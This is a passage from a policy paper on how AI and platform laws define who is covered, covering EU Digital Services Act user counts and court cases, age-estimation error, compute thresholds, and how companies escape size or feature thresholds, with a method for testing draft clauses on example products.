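The EU's Digital Services Act defines users very broadly. It counts a platform's "active recipients", who include anyone exposed to information the platform hosts, even if they never click, comment or buy. Garot (2026) explains in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* that a platform must count people even if they have not registered, have refused cookies or use the app instead of the website. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran says that people in EU countries where the company does not do business also count. Platforms should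 avoid counting anyone twice and should exclude bots where possible. They may also ignore accidental visits that did not expose the visitor to hosted information.

The EU's General Court, which hears challenges to the European Commission's decisions, has accepted that the minimum length for a visit to count can range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. So a 20-second visit could count on one platform but not on another.

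A threshold for users in one American state is harder to apply than an EU-wide one, for which a company only has to know that a user is somewhere in the EU. An internet address usually reveals the country, but a mobile network may route traffic through another state, and people who use a service for free have no billing address. Florida avoids this by counting daily users across the United States. Other states could do the same, using a national figure for the threshold and applying the duties only to users in the state.

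### Who reports the number

The Digital Services Act requires each platform or search engine to publish, at least every six months, its average number of users over the previous six months. *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), published by the Commission, explains this requirement. The Commission and national regulators can ask for more information, and the Commission can also rely on figures from other sources.

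Published user figures can be vague. According to *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon said only that its store had more than 45 million monthly users. That was enough to start the designation process but useless for comparing Amazon with other services. PPC Land reports that the Commission's list gives the adult site XNXX exactly 45 million, which looks more like a statement that the site has reached the threshold than a real count. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a specific figure for ChatGPT's search function, about 185.6 million EU users a month in the six months to September 30, 2026, but does not explain how the company calculated it.

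A fast-growing product can also cross the threshold months before a six-month reporting period ends. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reported an average of 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, almost four times the previous figure. The next average, for the six months to September, was 120.4 million. If the average rose steadily from one figure to the next, it passed 45 million in early April 2025, nearly six months before the end of the next reporting period. A drafter could require providers to give notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold, as the EU's AI Act does for training compute.

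Under Article 33 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the Commission ends a service's top-tier designation only if the service stays below the threshold of 45 million users for an uninterrupted year. Roblox, which is only just above the threshold, could not leave the top tier by publishing one low figure.

### Zalando's 83 million users

The Commission designated the German fashion retailer Zalando in April 2023 because it had more than 83 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando argued that only about 30 million of them counted. It sells its own stock and lets other companies sell through its Partner Programme. Only the programme makes it an online platform under the Act, because that is the only part of its business where it hosts information from others. Zalando based its figure of 30 million on the value of the programme's sales.

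On September 3, 2025, the General Court ruled against Zalando. The Court of Justice of the EU's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025) explains that Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen information from other sellers. When Zalando and a partner sold the same product, they shared one page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing details such as size. The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million visitors as having seen the partners' information.

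Sales are a poor measure of exposure because people who browse without buying still see the products. But counting every visitor probably overstates the total. Garot explains that the court accepted this because a threshold does not require an exact number, and an undercount would defeat the law's purpose. That reasoning is convincing for a service that is far above the threshold on any reasonable method, but less convincing for Zalando, whose true number could have been anywhere between 30 million and 83 million, a range that includes the threshold.

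Zalando also argued that the rules were too vague, that companies counted in different ways, and that a large audience does not necessarily make a shop risky. The court rejected Zalando's arguments about legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality. The company told Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common method leads to "an incoherent, uneven application of the law".

Zalando has appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) reports six grounds, including that the General Court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof. In November 2025, Amazon lost a challenge to its own designation.

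If the ruling stands, a company that cannot tell which of its users should be counted has to count them all. Unlike COPPA's actual-knowledge test, this gives companies a reason to measure carefully. But to prove a lower number, Zalando might have to record which visitors looked at which sellers' goods, so the rule also gives companies a reason to track people.

The same problem can arise when only part of a chatbot service counts. ChatGPT's designation is based on users of its search function. Similarly, the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 based on the 51.7 million users of its Channels feature. OpenAI can presumably tell which conversations involved a search. If another company could not tell, the reasoning in *Zalando* suggests that the Commission could count everyone who used its chatbot.

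### The Meta and TikTok fee cases

The Commission charges designated services an annual supervision fee in proportion to their number of users. The fees came to about €54.8 million in 2025. User counts have to be more comparable between services for setting a fee than for applying a threshold. If a service has 90 million users and reports 120 million, it is above the 45 million threshold either way, but its basic share of the fee could rise by up to a third.

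For the 2023 fees, the Commission decided that it could not reliably compare the companies' own figures, because the companies had used different methods and sources and some had claimed confidentiality. It made its own estimates with a single method, using data from the market research companies Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and attached the method to each fee decision. Meta and TikTok sued. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the figures companies reported and asked for more information if those seemed wrong.

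The General Court rejected that argument in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* on September 10, 2025. It found that the Commission had good reason to doubt that the companies' methods were consistent, and that it could use a common method and outside data. But the court also found that the Commission had put the method in the wrong kind of legal document. Counting users is an essential part of calculating the fee, so the method belonged in a delegated act. The Commission has to consult national experts before adopting a delegated act, and the European Parliament and the Council can object before it takes effect.

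The court annulled the fee decisions for both companies. But it let the decisions remain in effect until the Commission replaces them, for at most 12 months after the judgments become final, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The companies therefore did not get their money back immediately.

The Commission had objected that a detailed method in a delegated act might need updating every year. The court answered that the Digital Services Act provides for delegated acts so that the method can change with markets and technology. It also ruled that the number of users must mean the same thing throughout the Act. The Commission may choose whether to set a counting method for designations, but Garot concludes that it is now effectively obliged to set one. It had not done so by July 2026.

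The Commission has appealed both judgments, which postpones the 12-month deadline. Eleven cases about the fees, including these two, were pending at the end of March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat also dispute the user metrics in the newer cases.

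A drafter could avoid much of this litigation by requiring a regulator to publish one counting method before the threshold takes effect. The method should specify the minimum visit that counts, how to count people who are not logged in, and what a company must do when it cannot separate two groups of users.

### Estimating how many users are children

Triggers based on the number or share of children also require information about users' ages. Companies can get it through age assurance, which means any method of checking or estimating a user's age. A company can ask for a birth date, inspect an identity document, estimate age from a face, infer it from behavior or rely on a signal from the user's phone. Children can easily lie about a birth date, and many have no identity document, so companies that want to measure a large audience often use estimates.

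The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that estimates age from photographs. Its 2024 evaluation ran six programs on about 11.5 million government photographs. On visa photographs, the average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces. Software with an average error of three years can easily tell a 10-year-old from a 30-year-old, but it will often confuse a 15-year-old with a 17-year-old. The laws in Florida and Australia require that finer distinction, because they depend on whether a user is under 16.

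Australia's government commissioned its own trial of age assurance before its minimum-age law took effect. In preliminary results that ABC News reported in June 2025, face scans estimated school students' ages to within 18 months in 85 percent of cases. The final report, published later that year, concluded that age assurance was feasible but that no single method suited every service.

These tests measure errors for individual people. When a company uses the same tools to estimate the share of its users who are children, the errors add up in a misleading way. Suppose that 3 percent of a service's users are children, and that a classifier correctly identifies 90 percent of the children but wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults. The share it reports is:

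(0.03 × 0.90) + (0.97 × 0.05) = 0.027 + 0.0485 = 0.0755, or 7.55 percent

Out of 10,000 users, the classifier flags 270 of the 300 children and 485 of the 9,700 adults. The reported share of children is two and a half times the true share, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged users are adults.

The distortion is worst for services with few children. If 30 percent of users were children, the same classifier would give 30.5 percent. If none were, it would give 5 percent, so a company relying on the raw result could never show that it qualified for Nebraska's exemption for services where fewer than 2 percent of users are minors.

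A company that knows the classifier's error rates can correct the result:

true share = (reported share − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0755 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 3 percent. But the correction is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. If the classifier flags 4 percent of adults but the company assumes 5 percent, the corrected result is about 1.9 percent, low enough for Nebraska's exemption. If it flags 6 percent, the result is about 4.1 percent. An error rate from a laboratory test may easily be off by a percentage point on a particular service, because an app used mostly by 19-year-olds will produce many more false flags than one used mostly by 50-year-olds.

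Checking a random sample by a more reliable method would often work better. If 3 percent of a service's users are children, a sample of 10,000 people would usually give a result between about 2.7 and 3.3 percent. The main difficulty is that people can refuse to take part, and children who have lied about their age have good reason to. Anonymous surveys by an outside organization could help, but they also depend on honest answers.

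Companies should also separate measuring their audience from deciding how to treat each user. To protect children, a company might treat everyone who looks younger than 25 as a possible child until they prove they are an adult. This catches more children but also flags many more adults, so counting everyone flagged would make the estimated share of children even less accurate. A law that sets a percentage should therefore specify whether companies have to correct for errors, whether they may use a sample, and who tests the classifier.

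### Collecting data to find out whether the law applies

Measuring ages can intrude on privacy, because a company may have to collect information about all its users, including adults, just to learn whether a law on children applies to it. The district court that blocked California's Design Code objected similarly to the law's age estimation duty. It thought the duty would make businesses collect "private information that users may not wish to share", and it doubted that this would serve children's privacy.

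The Ninth Circuit said that online businesses often already have audience data, which partly answers this objection. In its earlier ruling on SB 976, the court also noted that some NetChoice members can verify users' ages without asking them for anything.

The reply is strong for a large social network that already estimates ages to sell advertising. It is much weaker for a company that has deliberately collected little data, such as one whose search tool keeps no logs or whose companion app works without an account. Checks that run in the background can also be intrusive. For a chatbot, the most useful evidence of age may be what people write, and a company that analyzes it has to process some very private conversations. Users may not have expected the company to use their conversations this way, even though it already stores them.

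But a company that needs only a total does not have to keep a record of each person's age. It can check a sample, save the result and delete the data. The annex to the EU's Digital Markets Act, a separate law on the market power of large technology companies, calls for the "best approximation possible" of user numbers. The annex, as reproduced by the compliance company Prighter, also states that nothing in it gives companies a legal basis for tracking users.

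An American law could similarly ask for the best estimate from data that the company lawfully holds or can collect from a sample. Some estimates would be rough, and a company near the threshold would be tempted to choose one below it. The law could discourage that by presuming that a service is covered if its range of reasonable estimates includes the threshold. A company that disagreed could pay for a better measurement.

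### How counting compute compares

Counting training compute raises few of these privacy problems, because the total is a fact about machines. It also involves fewer companies.

| Measurement | Who has to measure carefully | First reliable answer | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers near the threshold | Before training, as an estimate | Cloud providers' billing records |
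| Number of users | Services near the threshold | After months of use | Logs; independent traffic estimates |
| Hours spent by children | Services of any size with young users | After launch; up to a year later in Florida | Mostly the company's own logs |
| Share who are children | Services of any size | After launch | Independent samples and surveys |

The maker of a companion app with 50,000 accounts knows, without removing duplicates, that it has fewer than a million users, just as most AI developers know that they are far below 10²⁶ operations. If the law instead sets a percentage, the company has to work out whether 2 percent or 10 percent of its users are children, using the same imperfect tools as a network with 50 million users but with far fewer staff. If the law also covers services because of how children use them, the company needs records of how much time children spend on the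 app as well. A drafter who chooses a percentage should let small companies use a cheap method, such as a standard survey.

Compute's main advantage is that the developer has an estimate of it before training starts. The developer of a new chatbot can also forecast how many users it will have, but much less reliably. Even an undisputed user count may not quickly settle whether the service is covered, as the long wait for ChatGPT's designation showed.

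The advantage is smaller for verification, because regulators also rely on companies' own figures for compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cloud providers' billing records as a check regulators could use now. The records show which chips a customer used and for how long, but each provider has records only for its own customers, and a developer with its own data center has no such bills. Electricity meters can reveal that a large group of chips is running, but meter readings alone cannot distinguish training a model from simulating the climate.

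Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that track their operations, but the counters are for finding faults and are not designed to resist tampering. The paper cites an estimate that secure meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread.

Billing records are useful because the cloud company keeps them to get paid and has no obvious reason to understate them. Regulators can look for similar records of users, such as app downloads, subscriptions and the audience figures that companies give advertisers. A company has a reason to report few users to a regulator and many to advertisers, so a large gap between the two figures would justify an investigation.

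## Preventing escape by redesign

A company close to being covered by a law can dispute how its computing power or users are counted, or it can change its product, structure or paperwork so that the law no longer applies. A drafter has to be able to distinguish the changes the legislature hoped for from those that defeat the law's purpose.

A genuine change removes what causes the harm. If a companion app stops asking unprompted questions about feelings, and its users depend on it less as a result, New York's 2025 law has worked even though it no longer covers the app. Evasion changes only the label or quantity that determines whether the law applies. The same app could invite new users to switch on a "check in on me" setting, then argue that they requested every emotional question. With self-exemption, the company changes nothing and decides that the law doesn't apply to it.

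On paper, evasion can look just like a genuine change. Only evidence about the harm itself can settle which one has happened.

### Character.AI's change for teenagers

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by November 25. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day, lowering the limit as the date approached. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was also introducing an age-checking system and building a replacement for the chats that would let teenagers make videos, stories and streams with the characters. The announcement followed a growing number of lawsuits by families, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

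The change went well beyond California's SB 243, which requires break reminders for known minors but lets them keep chatting. It looks genuine because it ended the activity that worried parents instead of renaming it.

That judgment depends partly on the age checks, which Bloomberg Government said had raised questions. If the checks mistook 10 percent of 500,000 teenage users for adults, 50,000 teenagers would still have open-ended chats in the adult version of the product. It also depends on what teenagers can still use, which eSafety, the Australian regulator, describes as "non-chat features". If a teenager could return every night to an interactive story in which the same character remembered her and replied to her, the relationship would continue even though the feature wasn't called chat.

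Even a genuine change at one company may just move its users elsewhere. According to Pew, ChatGPT had more than six times as many American teenage users as Character.AI in 2025, so teenagers who lost their chats had an obvious alternative. This is a reason for a law to cover general assistants too, but it doesn't make Character.AI's change an evasion.

### Employers that exempted themselves

The best evidence on self-exemption comes from hiring. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, an employer meets that test if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other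 criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

Usually only the employer knows how much weight it gives a tool. If an employer gives a software score 40 percent of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and references 30 percent each, the law covers the software because the score outweighs every other criterion. If the employer then raises the interview to 40 percent and cuts references to 20, the law stops applying, even though the score still counts for 40 percent.

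For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators from Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The study calls this "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many do not.

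The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, and some of them may well have been right. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, which is a real change for New York applicants. The 26 were a small group who chose to answer, and the sample leaned toward employers that hire Cornell graduates. The replies show that employers commonly said the law did not apply to them, but not how often they were wrong.

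According to ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, several companies put audits aside after the city's final rules of April 2023 clarified how much weight a tool's output needed to have for the law to cover the tool. The companies said that humans were involved enough in their decisions. The more precise definition had made that reason easier to give and shown companies how to stay outside the law.

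Employers had another reason not to publish an audit that showed bias. The law does not prohibit biased tools, but the audit could help someone sue under other discrimination laws. *Null Compliance* cites interviews in which auditors said that some clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

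Enforcement depended on complaints, but rejected candidates can rarely know how an employer weighed a score. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the right department. That department had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

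Those 32 companies had all posted something, so the Comptroller's figures show how poorly the city checked the employers it could see but provide little evidence about employers that had exempted themselves. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

This experience is a good guide to chatbot laws that depend on a product's "primary" purpose or its maker's intent. A company that sells a general assistant can decide privately that the assistant's purpose is productivity, just as an employer can decide that its software is only one factor among several. But chatbots are easier to investigate, because anyone can open an account and talk to one. Self-exemption is less of a danger in frontier-AI laws, because few companies can afford the largest training runs and regulators mostly know who they are.

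A drafter can make self-exemption visible by requiring companies to explain it. For example, the drafter could require any company that offers the public a chatbot with memory either to comply with the companion law or to file a one-page statement of why the law does not cover it. The regulator could then read these statements instead of searching hundreds of websites for missing documents. Makers of harmless products would have some paperwork, but they could easily tell whether they had to file.

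### Heavier cars

When companies do redesign a product to suit a rule, they can make the original problem worse. Japan's fuel-economy targets become easier in steps as a car's weight increases. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) looked for unusually large numbers of cars at the weights where the target becomes easier. They estimated that carmakers had made 10 percent of Japanese vehicles heavier in response to the policy, by an average of 110 kilograms.

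Heavier cars use more fuel, though the rules were meant to reduce fuel use. They are also more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate that the extra danger from the added weight costs Japan about $1 billion a year.

Florida's test for heavy use by children could have a similar effect. The video app described earlier is over the 10 percent threshold because 45,000 of its 400,000 daily users under 16 are heavy users. If the app adds a daily quiz that attracts another 60,000 children for a few minutes a day, the share of heavy users eventually falls to 9.8 percent. The law then stops applying, although every heavy user spends as much time on the app as before and more children use it.

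We cannot use the 10 percent figure for Japanese cars to predict how many AI companies would redesign their systems to escape a law. More generally, Ito and Sallee found that a rule distorts products more when companies can easily change the attribute it depends on. By that standard, a marketing label is a very weak trigger, and a feature that users barely notice is not much better. Training compute is stronger, because a developer who cuts it usually gets a weaker model.

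Basing a rule on a secondary attribute can still be worthwhile. In Ito and Sallee's simulations without trading between carmakers, weight-based targets were more efficient than a single target because they spread the cost of compliance more evenly, although they also distorted the weight of cars, which offset part of this benefit. Revenue tests in AI laws also adjust duties to what companies can bear, so a drafter might accept some avoidance in return.

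### Firms with 49 employees

Companies that appear to stay below a size threshold may really be small or may only report that they are. French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, share profits with staff and meet other requirements. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used tax data from 1995 to 2007 and found far fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. They concluded that many firms stayed small to avoid the requirements, which cost larger firms about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor.

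They doubted that lying by the firms explained much, because workers are hard to hide, the penalties were heavy, and France employed 2,190 inspectors to check on firms in 2009.

*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recounted employees from payroll records, which are much harder to manipulate than the headcount on a tax return. In the payroll count, the spike in firms with 49 employees disappeared. Around the threshold, the share of firms that reported fewer employees than they had on their payroll rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent. Firms with 50 employees became much more likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, so that they reported 49.

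Under-reporting their headcount seems to have let firms avoid setting up a works council. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25 percent to 60 percent when the declared headcount passed 49, but it barely changed at that point in the payroll count, which is closer to the count used in the law. Firms that under-reported also grew about as much as the others, so most do not seem to have held back hiring.

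The payroll evidence is more convincing about the spike. It doesn't refute the whole cost estimate, because Garicano and colleagues relied mainly on a general shortage of firms above the threshold and got similar results from payroll data. But it does change the remedy, since better wording can stop a company from redesigning itself around a definition, but catching false reports requires a second source of data.

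French companies faced no tax penalty for reporting incorrect headcounts, and inspectors had little reason to check them. Companies' own figures for training compute or monthly users could have the same weakness if nobody verifies them. Revenue is safer because outside auditors examine it for other reasons.

Researchers could see the French and Japanese patterns because they had data on thousands of firms and cars. Far fewer developers train models near 10²⁶ operations, so a suspicious cluster just below that number might contain only two or three models. Regulators would have to examine each one separately.

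### Ways around each trigger

| Trigger | Evasion | Genuine change |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Stop just below the number, move computing to a stage the law doesn't count, or build on another company's model | Train a less capable model |
| Capability | Tune the model to score low on the named test | Remove the dangerous ability |
| Developer | Split the company or move revenue to an affiliate | Usually none, since size is not itself the harm |
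| Feature | Drop one listed behavior, or sell a companion as a productivity tool | Remove whatever makes users dependent |
| User | Ban children in the terms of use without checking ages | Keep children out, or make the product safe for them |
| Usage | Split the service, or add light users to lower an average | Reduce heavy use |

The simplest way to avoid a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is to stop training at, say, 9.9 × 10²⁵, which gives up only 1 percent of the training and almost none of the capability. Developers can also make a model more capable than its counted training would suggest. *Beyond Training* lists four methods identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, enlarging an already trained model, and using an unusually large amount of computing for each answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*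 adds distillation (training on another model's outputs) and splitting a training run across reporting boundaries.

Whether these measures work depends on how the law counts training operations. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and an independent company trains it further with 4 × 10²⁵, the finished model has had 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations of training, but neither company has used 10²⁶ itself. Probably neither is a frontier developer under California's definition. The EU would treat the second company as a provider, because its modification used half as much computing as the original training, which is above the EU's limit of one third.

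Companies at the frontier have little reason now to redesign their systems to escape the law. They compete on capability, and the American state laws mostly require them to publish, report and follow their own safety plans. Developers just behind them are more likely to try it, and it would become more attractive to everyone if a legislature required something expensive, such as a license for each model.

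Cloud companies could help detect developers who evade a computing-power threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for these companies to track each customer's chip use and issue warnings at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A developer could still divide its training among several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share their totals. Software can recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

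New York's 2025 law covers only systems with all three behaviors it lists, so a company can escape it by dropping any one. If the law required only two, the maker of a companion app with all three would have to drop two to escape. But the law would then also cover many general assistants, because they remember users and will discuss personal matters.

A software company can split a service with very little work. The maker of a companion app with 1.6 million users could offer its romantic characters in one app and its friendly ones in another. If half the users moved, each app would have 800,000, below the million-user threshold in the Utah and Nebraska bills. The two apps could still share a model, a staff and an office. By contrast, Garicano and colleagues point out that a French firm that splits into subsidiaries has to keep separate accounts and show that each part runs independently.

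### What the remedies cost in clarity

A clear rule is the easiest to escape, because companies can see exactly where it ends. Broader wording makes escape harder, but it leaves honest companies less sure whether the law covers them, and in the United States it can also open the law to a vagueness challenge.

A similarity clause extends coverage to products that do much the same things as covered ones. The May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 covered any model trained with enough compute that it could "reasonably be expected" to perform similarly to, or better than, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That would have covered a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under that figure, but developers would have had to predict test results before training and guess which benchmarks counted. Because the comparison was fixed at 2024, the clause would also have covered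 a growing number of ordinary models each year.

Such a clause is clearer if an agency can turn it into a number. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that doing so has been legally riskier for federal agencies since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the rule that courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. If Congress copied the SB 1047 clause, it would need to state explicitly that an agency may set and update the compute figure. Even then, the agency might not be able to switch to another measure.

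The final version of SB 1047 covered a model fine-tuned from a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. This rule was precise, but it gave companies another number to stay below. It also applied only if the original model was covered, so it would have missed the second company in the example above. A law could instead count all the computing power used on a model and its predecessors, whoever did the work. The last company in the chain would then need figures from the others, and would have to estimate any they had not published.

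"Capable of" wording prevents a company from escaping a law by renaming a product or by turning a feature off while leaving users able to turn it on. The wording is least clear for general models, which can imitate a companion, a therapist or a lawyer if a user asks. Limiting the phrase to ordinary use, as suggested earlier for SB 243, and to settings that the company offers makes it clearer which systems are covered. The law would then miss behavior that only a determined user can produce. That is usually acceptable when the harm is dependence, but less so for weapons, because determined users are the main concern there.

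Counting affiliates together takes much less work, because company lawyers already know which firms are under common control. California's SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue together, and a drafter could apply the same rule to computing power and users. For users, the law should combine only services that are substantially similar. Otherwise, a company's bank chatbot would count toward the total for its companion app. The two halves of the split companion app would clearly be similar enough to combine. The rule doesn't cover independent companies that cooperate by contract, like the two that trained one model in turn.

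Designation lets a regulator apply the law to a product that falls below its numerical thresholds, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. A company below the threshold cannot be sure it will stay outside the law, but it has no extra duties until the regulator designates it, and its status is clear afterwards. This makes designation fairer than a vague definition that applies from the first day. But it is slow and suits a handful of large models or services better than hundreds of small apps. The regulator should have to publish its criteria and reasons, and the company should be able to appeal.

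A general anti-avoidance rule, of the kind found in many tax laws, disregards steps that a company takes mainly to escape a law. If a chatbot law copied this rule unchanged, it would still apply to a company that removed memory and emotional questions mainly to escape the law, even though the removal made its product safer. The rule should therefore apply only if the change also leaves the risk to users substantially the same. Whether it does is hard to judge in advance, and proving a company's purpose requires internal documents. A drafter can limit the resulting unfairness by requiring the regulator to give notice first and by penalizing only what the company does afterwards.

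Some changes make escape less rewarding without making the law vaguer. Japan's targets for cars dropped in steps as weight increased, which gave carmakers a strong reason to reach the next step. The United States bases its targets on a car's size and lowers them gradually as size increases, so no particular size is worth reaching. An AI law could similarly add duties at several levels instead of imposing them all at one. In 2019, France made some duties apply only after a firm had exceeded the threshold for five years in a row. This gave firms less reason to hide temporary growth, but a five-year delay would be far too long for a chatbot.

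Periodic revision lets lawmakers close a gap after they have seen companies use it, without having to make the law less precise, but the gap stays open until the revision takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that a US federal agency usually needs several months to several years to consult the public and finish a rule, although Congress can shorten the process or set a deadline. Before each revision, the agency should find out which products have left the law's coverage since the last one and how those products changed. If New York City had required employers to explain why they dropped their audits in 2023, it could have learned within months how they were interpreting its new definition.

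## Testing a draft clause on real products

A drafter can find many gaps and excesses before companies do, by trying the draft on products that already exist. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the harm that the law should prevent.
2. List products that the law should cover and products that it should leave out.
3. Run the clause on each product, using only the words of the draft.
4. Count the products it misses and the ones it wrongly covers, and mark those where the text leaves real doubt.
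5. Revise the clause and run it on the whole list again.

Lawyers already do part of this. VonCannon and colleagues tested SB 243's definition on products including a hotel's virtual concierge, a bank's financial wellness bot and a "study buddy" for students, and concluded that the law could cover each of them. But they chose products that legislators probably did not have in mind, so the test could show only whether the definition was too broad. A drafter who does not also test products that the law ought to cover may narrow a clause until it excludes some of them, without noticing.

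### The harm and the list

*Pinning Down an Octopus* (Tomić and Štimac, 2025), a study of the EU's AI Act, argues that policies fail more often because the problem was badly defined than because the goals or tools were wrong. It distinguishes a conceptual definition, which marks out a regulator's territory, from an operational one, which breaks the problem into parts that someone can act on. "Teenagers becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot" is more useful than "harm to children from AI", which only marks out territory, because a drafter can say which products might cause the dependence.

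The example here uses that harm and a very different one, help with a catastrophic attack, such as one with a biological weapon. The six products are invented but typical:

- **Frontier model sold by API.** Its developer trained it with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $2 billion a year. Customers reach it only through an API, an interface that lets their own software send it requests.
- **General assistant.** It has 100 million monthly users, many of them teenagers, and remembers past chats. Its maker is as large as the API developer and trained a similar model.
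- **Companion app.** It has 200,000 users, and a small company runs it on a licensed model.
- **School tutor.** Schools buy it for their pupils. It remembers each pupil's progress and offers encouragement before tests. It has 1.2 million users a month in term time and 100,000 in July.
- **Game character.** The game has 5 million monthly players, of whom 600,000 talk to the character. The studio has blocked every topic outside the game.
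- **Shop's support bot.** This is the shoe shop's bot described earlier, which remembers personal chats and has 100,000 conversations a month.

A law on emotional dependence should cover the companion app and the general assistant, since many people use assistants as companions. A law on catastrophic attacks should cover the API model and the general assistant. The other four products run on licensed models, whose developers are in a better position to deal with dangerous abilities.

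Some of these choices are debatable, especially leaving the tutor out of the law on dependence. The drafter should still write them down before testing the clause, because a drafter who sees the results first may be tempted to adjust the list until the clause looks good.

### Running four clauses

The compute clause is SB 53's test for a large frontier developer, which requires more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in revenue. The second clause is SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, with its exemptions, as given in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025).

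The conversation clause comes from the Nebraska Legislature's *Saving Human Connection Act* (2026). It covers any generative AI system with an interface that "approximates or simulates conversation", and Gluck and Fryc list it among the definitions that have no exclusions. The million-user clause comes from the Nebraska Legislature's *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act* (2026). It covers only systems that hold human-like conversations with an ordinary person, are likely to be used by minors and have at least a million monthly users.

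| Product | Compute clause | SB 243 definition | Conversation clause | Million-user clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model sold by API | Covered | **Doubtful** | **Doubtful** | Not covered |
| General assistant | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Companion app | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| School tutor | Not covered | **Doubtful** | Covered | **Doubtful** |
| Game character | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | **Doubtful** |
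| Shop's support bot | Not covered | **Doubtful** | Covered | Not covered |

A cell is doubtful if a lawyer for the company and a lawyer for the state could each make a respectable argument from the text. A drafter can ask two colleagues to argue the two sides.

SB 243 may not cover the API model. The law applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to "a user" but does not say whether a programmer testing requests is a user. The conversation clause is similarly unclear, because text goes back and forth through an API much as it does in a chat, but mostly between two computers.

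SB 243 has no exemption for education. An AI tutor that only marks algebra would probably not meet a pupil's social needs, but one that encourages pupils and remembers them might. Adam's Law, which borrows SB 243's definition, exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for education and employers that offer one only to their staff. Adam's Law doesn't mention schools, so a court could infer that the legislature meant to cover them.

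Whether the million-user clause covers the tutor depends on the month, because the clause sets no period for averaging user numbers. It covers the game character if the "service" is the whole game, which has 5 million users, but not if it is only the character, which has 600,000. Either problem could be fixed by adding a few words.

Some readers would also mark the general assistant as doubtful under SB 243. The Future of Privacy Forum expected uncertainty about general-purpose products to continue (*Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, 2025), but Adam's Law has since removed most of it, for the reasons given earlier.

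### Counting the errors

| Clause | Dependence: missed | Dependence: wrongly covered | Attack: missed | Attack: wrongly covered | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SB 243 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Conversation | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Million-user | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The SB 243 definition is the best starting point for a law on dependence, and the compute clause is the best for a law on attacks. The wording of each clause was the same in both tests, so the ranking changed only because the harm was different.

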